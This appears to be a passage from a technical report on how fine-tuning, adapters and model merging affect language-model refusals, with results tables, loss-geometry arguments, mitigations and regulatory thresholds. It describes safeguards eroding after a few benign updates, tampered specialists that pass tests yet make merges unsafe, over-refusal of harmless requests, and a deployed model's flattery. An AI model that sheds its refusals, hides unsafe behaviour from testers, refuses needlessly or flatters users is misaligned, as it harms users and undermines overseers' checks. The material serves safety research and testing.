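A developer who keeps separate specialists, or even separate upper layers for each kind of writing, has to make several models safe instead of one. Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning such a model into a specialist can weaken or remove those refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that a few malicious examples could undo the refusals, and that ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it could weaken them too. The result for ordinary data matters more here, because a team that trains a mathematics specialist has no reason to expect its data to make the model less safe.

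### One hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little training it takes to make a chat model less safe. They fine-tuned two chat models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Each model went through the examples five times in batches of 20, for a total of 25 weight updates. The researchers then gave each model harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and another language model judged whether its answers were unsafe. They repeated the experiment with versions of both models that had first received extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusals.

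The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
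| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. After 100 examples, three of the four versions with this training were less safe than the ordinary version of the same model. Another harmless dataset, Dolly, gave rates between 64.5% and 79.6%.

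The training was rough enough that Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0. A developer would probably notice that drop and discard the model. But Qwen lost fewer than five points on the same test and still answered 63.6% of the harmful requests, so a check of general ability wouldn't reliably catch the safety problem.

Adapters did much better, at least with little data. After 100 examples, LoRA left the two ordinary chat models slightly safer than before. The protection weakened as the data grew, and 5,000 examples is a realistic amount because Apple suggested it as the minimum for a complex task.

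Published specialist models vary a good deal in safety. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) reports that MedGemma, a medical model, refused 99% of unsafe medical requests. Mathstral, a mathematics model, responded safely to 92% of a set of sensitive questions, and a Qwen coding model wrote insecure code in 18% of tests. Gan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to specialisation. However, each figure comes from a different test, and none of the tests included the models these specialists were built from, so the figures can't show how much safety each specialist lost. MedGemma's result does show that a specialist can be very safe in its own domain.

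These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning to train on harmless examples. Specialists trained with RL may keep more of their refusals, because in Huan and colleagues' comparison RL on mathematics damaged other abilities far less than supervised fine-tuning did. That comparison didn't measure refusals, however.

### Why refusals break so easily

An obvious explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Ordinary Llama fine-tuned on these examples gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% when fine-tuned on 100 random examples. Selecting examples this way therefore reduced the damage to safety, but most of it remained.

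Two recent papers look instead at the shape of the loss around the safe model's weights. If training moves those weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the loss on the model's proper refusals rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the refusals respond to movement in each direction. This has the same form as Ding and colleagues' explanation of how later training damages mathematics. For refusals, $F$ is large in only a few directions. Guo and colleagues estimate about eight in each block of weights they examined, against 11 for science questions.

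A few sensitive directions among billions ought to be easy to miss. If ten directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights, a random step puts on average about a billionth of its squared length into them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training hits them anyway because it doesn't move in a straight line. Suppose it starts out at right angles to a sensitive direction, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards it with a constant acceleration $\gamma$. After a time $t$, the weights have moved $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$ in the sensitive direction. If the sharpness in that direction is $\lambda$, the damage is

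$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

so twice as much training does 16 times as much damage. Springer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the damage grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$ early in training. One assumption is that the model starts out perfectly aligned, which no real model does, though they say that weaker conditions are enough.

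A law like this predicts that a model will look safe for a while and then fail quickly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found roughly this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples. They tracked how far the weights moved in the direction that training on harmful answers would take them. As this distance grew from 0 to 6.0, a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The distance then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.0. A developer who tested this model early in training would have wrongly concluded that the training was safe.

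The damaged models still seem to recognise harmful requests. Guo and colleagues copied the activity in the safe model's last layer into the damaged model for the same prompt, and this recovered 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. Starting every reply with "I'm sorry" also cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly breaks the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal.

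Repairing the damage takes only a small number of safety examples. Ten brought the rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. For a developer with many variants, finding out which ones need repair is harder than repairing them.

### Keeping refusals during training

A developer can also try to prevent the loss of safety. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat it as ordinary forgetting and borrow remedies from *continual learning*, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained it with LoRA on school mathematics or code, both free of harmful content.

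| Method | What it does | Unsafe answers after mathematics | Mathematics score | Unsafe answers after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing to protect safety | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | Replays safety examples and matches the safe model's outputs on them | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of each update that would hurt stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
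| LwF | Keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax | Merges the safe model with the specialist afterwards | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |

DER (Dark Experience Replay) adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2\big]$$

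Here $x$ is a stored safety prompt, $z$ is the list of raw token scores that the safe model gave for it, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's list. In effect, an earlier version of the model acts as a teacher on a small set of prompts, much as Z.ai uses saved checkpoints to restore skills in GLM-5. DER needed only 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 mathematics problems.

A-GEM is a one-sided version of gradient surgery. Its success seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' argument that methods based only on gradients can't protect safety. But their objection is mainly to constraints fixed at the start of training, and A-GEM may avoid it by checking against the stored examples as the weights change.

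A model trained with DER may refuse too many harmless requests. In a separate experiment, Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the mathematics data harmful. The DER model then refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% for LwF. Needless refusals also fail users, such as someone frightened by a positive medical test. However, when the harmful share rose to a fifth, the LwF model gave unsafe answers to 55.6% of harmful requests.

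Gan and colleagues don't change the specialist's weights but correct its answers as it writes them. After the first few tokens, their software checks for signs of an unsafe answer. If it finds any, it uses a general model's internal activity to steer the specialist for the next 50 tokens. This cut insecure code from 18% to 14% and raised safe responses from the mathematics model from 92% to 96%. Answers took about 1.3 times as long.

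### What merging does to refusals

Replay requires safety data, which people who fine-tune a downloaded model seldom have. Merging can work without it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety without any extra safety data. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, Thakkar (2024) describes adding the task vector from safety training to Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance, which became substantially safer and lost little or none of their skill.

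But a merge can also pass on bad behaviour. The standard warning is Hammoud and colleagues' *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), which showed that one poorly aligned model could make a merge with well-aligned ones unsafe. Later merging methods try to find and protect the weights responsible for safety. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) warns that a specialist that someone has tampered with can pass safety tests on its own and still make the merged model unsafe. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the arithmetic used to add safety to a model can also remove it, and treats safe merging of medical specialists as an open problem.

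Merging even two well-understood models can give surprising results. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tried to improve *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, by mixing chat models with the base models they came from. On a hard knowledge test, the base version of Gemma-3-12B had a calibration error of 0.024, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by about two percentage points on average. The chat version's error was 0.533.

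| Share of chat model | Strict instructions | Competition mathematics | Knowledge | Calibration error | Toxicity test (higher is safer) | Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 19.4 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 90% | 76.2 | 55.1 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 100% (chat) | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

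On the usual tests, the 90% blend kept 98% of the chat model's gain in following instructions and in mathematics, scored slightly higher on knowledge and was better calibrated. But it kept only 35% of the gain on the toxicity test. If that score had changed in proportion to the weights, the blend would have scored about 82 instead of 58.

The toxicity scores are odd, though, because the base model and the blends with 10%, 20% and 30% of the chat model all scored exactly 43.2. This could happen if they were giving the same answer to nearly every question. Part of the drop may therefore be a lost ability to take the test, and the text that these blends write is worth checking.

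Hu and colleagues argue that such a blend adds no new risk, because it is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results for Qwen-2.5-7B don't quite support this. One blend did worse than the base model on the toxicity test (57.8 against 60.3), and another showed more hazardous knowledge (62.5) than either the base model (60.8) or the chat model (58.4). The differences are small, but they show that a blend isn't guaranteed to be as safe as the base model.

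Adding a safety specialist to a merge doesn't guarantee a safe result either. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five adapters, one each for mathematics, code, instruction following, several languages and safety, then merged them. They saved each adapter at eight points in its training, from a quarter of the best length to five times the best length. The table gives each merging method's highest rate of refusing harmful requests across those eight points.

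| Method | 0.8B model | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.5% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 10.0% | 30.5% | 50.0% |
| TIES | 24.0% | 36.0% | 68.5% |
| DARE with TIES | 23.5% | 45.5% | 61.5% |

The plain average keeps a fifth of each task vector, which evidently isn't enough to preserve the safety specialist's behaviour. Even the best merge failed to refuse nearly a third of the harmful requests. Kozodoi and colleagues also tried a greedy soup, which chose specialists by accuracy and so could leave out the safety specialist altogether. With this method, the 4B model refused at most 23% of harmful requests. A developer who tunes a merge needs to score it on safety too.

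Safety tests can miss other damage. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that merging models with 7 to 70 billion weights to align them with human preferences can make their text degenerate even when overall performance seems to improve.

### How many combinations there are to test

If a developer can switch on any set of $n$ adapters at once, the number of non-empty combinations is

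$$2^n - 1$$

Five adapters have 31 possible combinations, counting each adapter alone, and ten have 1,023. New versions increase the total just as quickly. Five adapters with three versions each also have 1,023 combinations ($4^5 - 1$), because each adapter can be off or in any one of its three versions.

If the developer tries 500 harmful requests on each combination, a person or an automated grader has to judge 15,500 answers for five adapters and 511,500 for ten. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a model that fails 0.6% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 500 tests. That model would fail about 6,000 times in a million such requests.

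Most developers can avoid the worst of this. Macaron uses one adapter at a time, so a version with five adapters has five variants to test, plus the base model and the software that chooses between adapters. Mind Lab would also want to test what happens when one adapter takes over from another, and five adapters have 20 possible handovers. With merging or distillation, only the final model reaches users, so developers can concentrate full safety testing on it.

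Safety testing would be much less work if tests of individual models predicted how the merged model behaves. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested this with two safety specialists built from Gemma-3-1B. They trained one to grade medical requests on a four-point scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguised them.

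| Model | Correct grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

An equally weighted average of the two specialists kept 88% of the gain in refusing but only 16% of the gain in grading. The cosine between their task vectors was 0.011, so the usual warning sign was absent. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the vectors' different sizes. The refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. TIES, which resolves sign conflicts in favour of the larger total, chose the refusal specialist's sign in 73.5% of them.

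Size is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers retrained the refusal specialist on the same number of examples as the grading specialist, the plain average still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly. DARE with TIES rose to 20.0%, but its refusals fell to 29.2%, close to the starting model's rate. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so many of these models probably weren't giving a usable grade. They may still be able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones but fail to report the difference in the required form.

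A developer could not have foreseen the problem with the merge from either specialist's own results. This was one pair of very small models, and larger ones may combine more predictably. Until somebody shows that they do, each new merge needs its own safety tests. An adapter used alone avoids the unpredictability of merging.

### What laboratories and regulators count as a new model

OpenAI tests its main variants separately. Its system card for GPT-5 focuses on the main fast and reasoning models and puts results for other versions in an appendix. When the company specialised GPT-5 for coding in September 2025, it published an addendum on the new model, GPT-5-Codex. The addendum describes extra safety training against harmful tasks and against malicious instructions hidden in the material the model reads, and limits on the coding agent's access to the user's computer and the internet. A company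 can do this for a few specialists a year, but it could hardly do it for each adapter in a catalogue of a million.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it trained the model. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did, and the company's duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of $10^{23}$ operations for most general-purpose models, or a third of $10^{25}$ for those that the Act classes as a systemic risk. A laboratory that specialises its own model stays responsible for the result, which the guidelines treat as part of the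 same model's life cycle.

Few specialists take anywhere near a third of the computation used to train the original model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, everything after the pretraining stages took about 19% as long as those stages did. The amount of computation is also a poor guide to what a modification has done to a model's safety. Guo and colleagues made Llama answer three-quarters of harmful requests with 25 updates, which took well under a millionth of the computation used to train it. A company that fine-tunes a model may have other duties under the Act because of the product it builds.

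### Where separate parts make a system safer

Keeping parts separate can also protect safety. If late training weakens a model's refusals, a developer can train a safety specialist separately and add it at the end, as Ai2 did with BAR. The experiments with harmless examples make this argument for BAR more plausible, but they used supervised fine-tuning, whereas the late stages that worried Ai2 use RL.

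Unlike mathematics, safety isn't a separate domain, because a dangerous request can look like a coding task or a medical question. A request-level router may then send it to the coding or medical specialist, and a safety adapter that never receives the request can't refuse it. Each specialist must therefore be able to refuse dangerous requests itself, or the system needs a check that every request passes through. BAR partly avoids this problem because its safety expert normally contributes to every token.

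Separate parts are also easier to withdraw. In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back a whole update to stop GPT-4o's flattery. If the fault had been in an adapter for casual chat, people using the model for code might never have seen it. Any flaw in a generalist reaches every use, but so does a single repair, while a developer with ten specialists may have to find and fix the same fault ten times.

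Routing can itself be a safeguard. ChatGPT, for example, routes sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that instead redirected some requests from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, which presumably could do less harm with them.

The medical test shows why a company might prefer this to refusing. If dangerous requests are as rare as the disease, and the detector makes the same errors as the test, about 98% of the requests it flags are harmless. Refusing them all would mostly turn away people who asked for nothing wrong. If the system sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead, those people still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This works only if the weaker model still refuses the dangerous requests. A company can also do this without specialists in proofs or fiction, by putting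 the same detector in front of one generalist and keeping an older model for the requests it flags.
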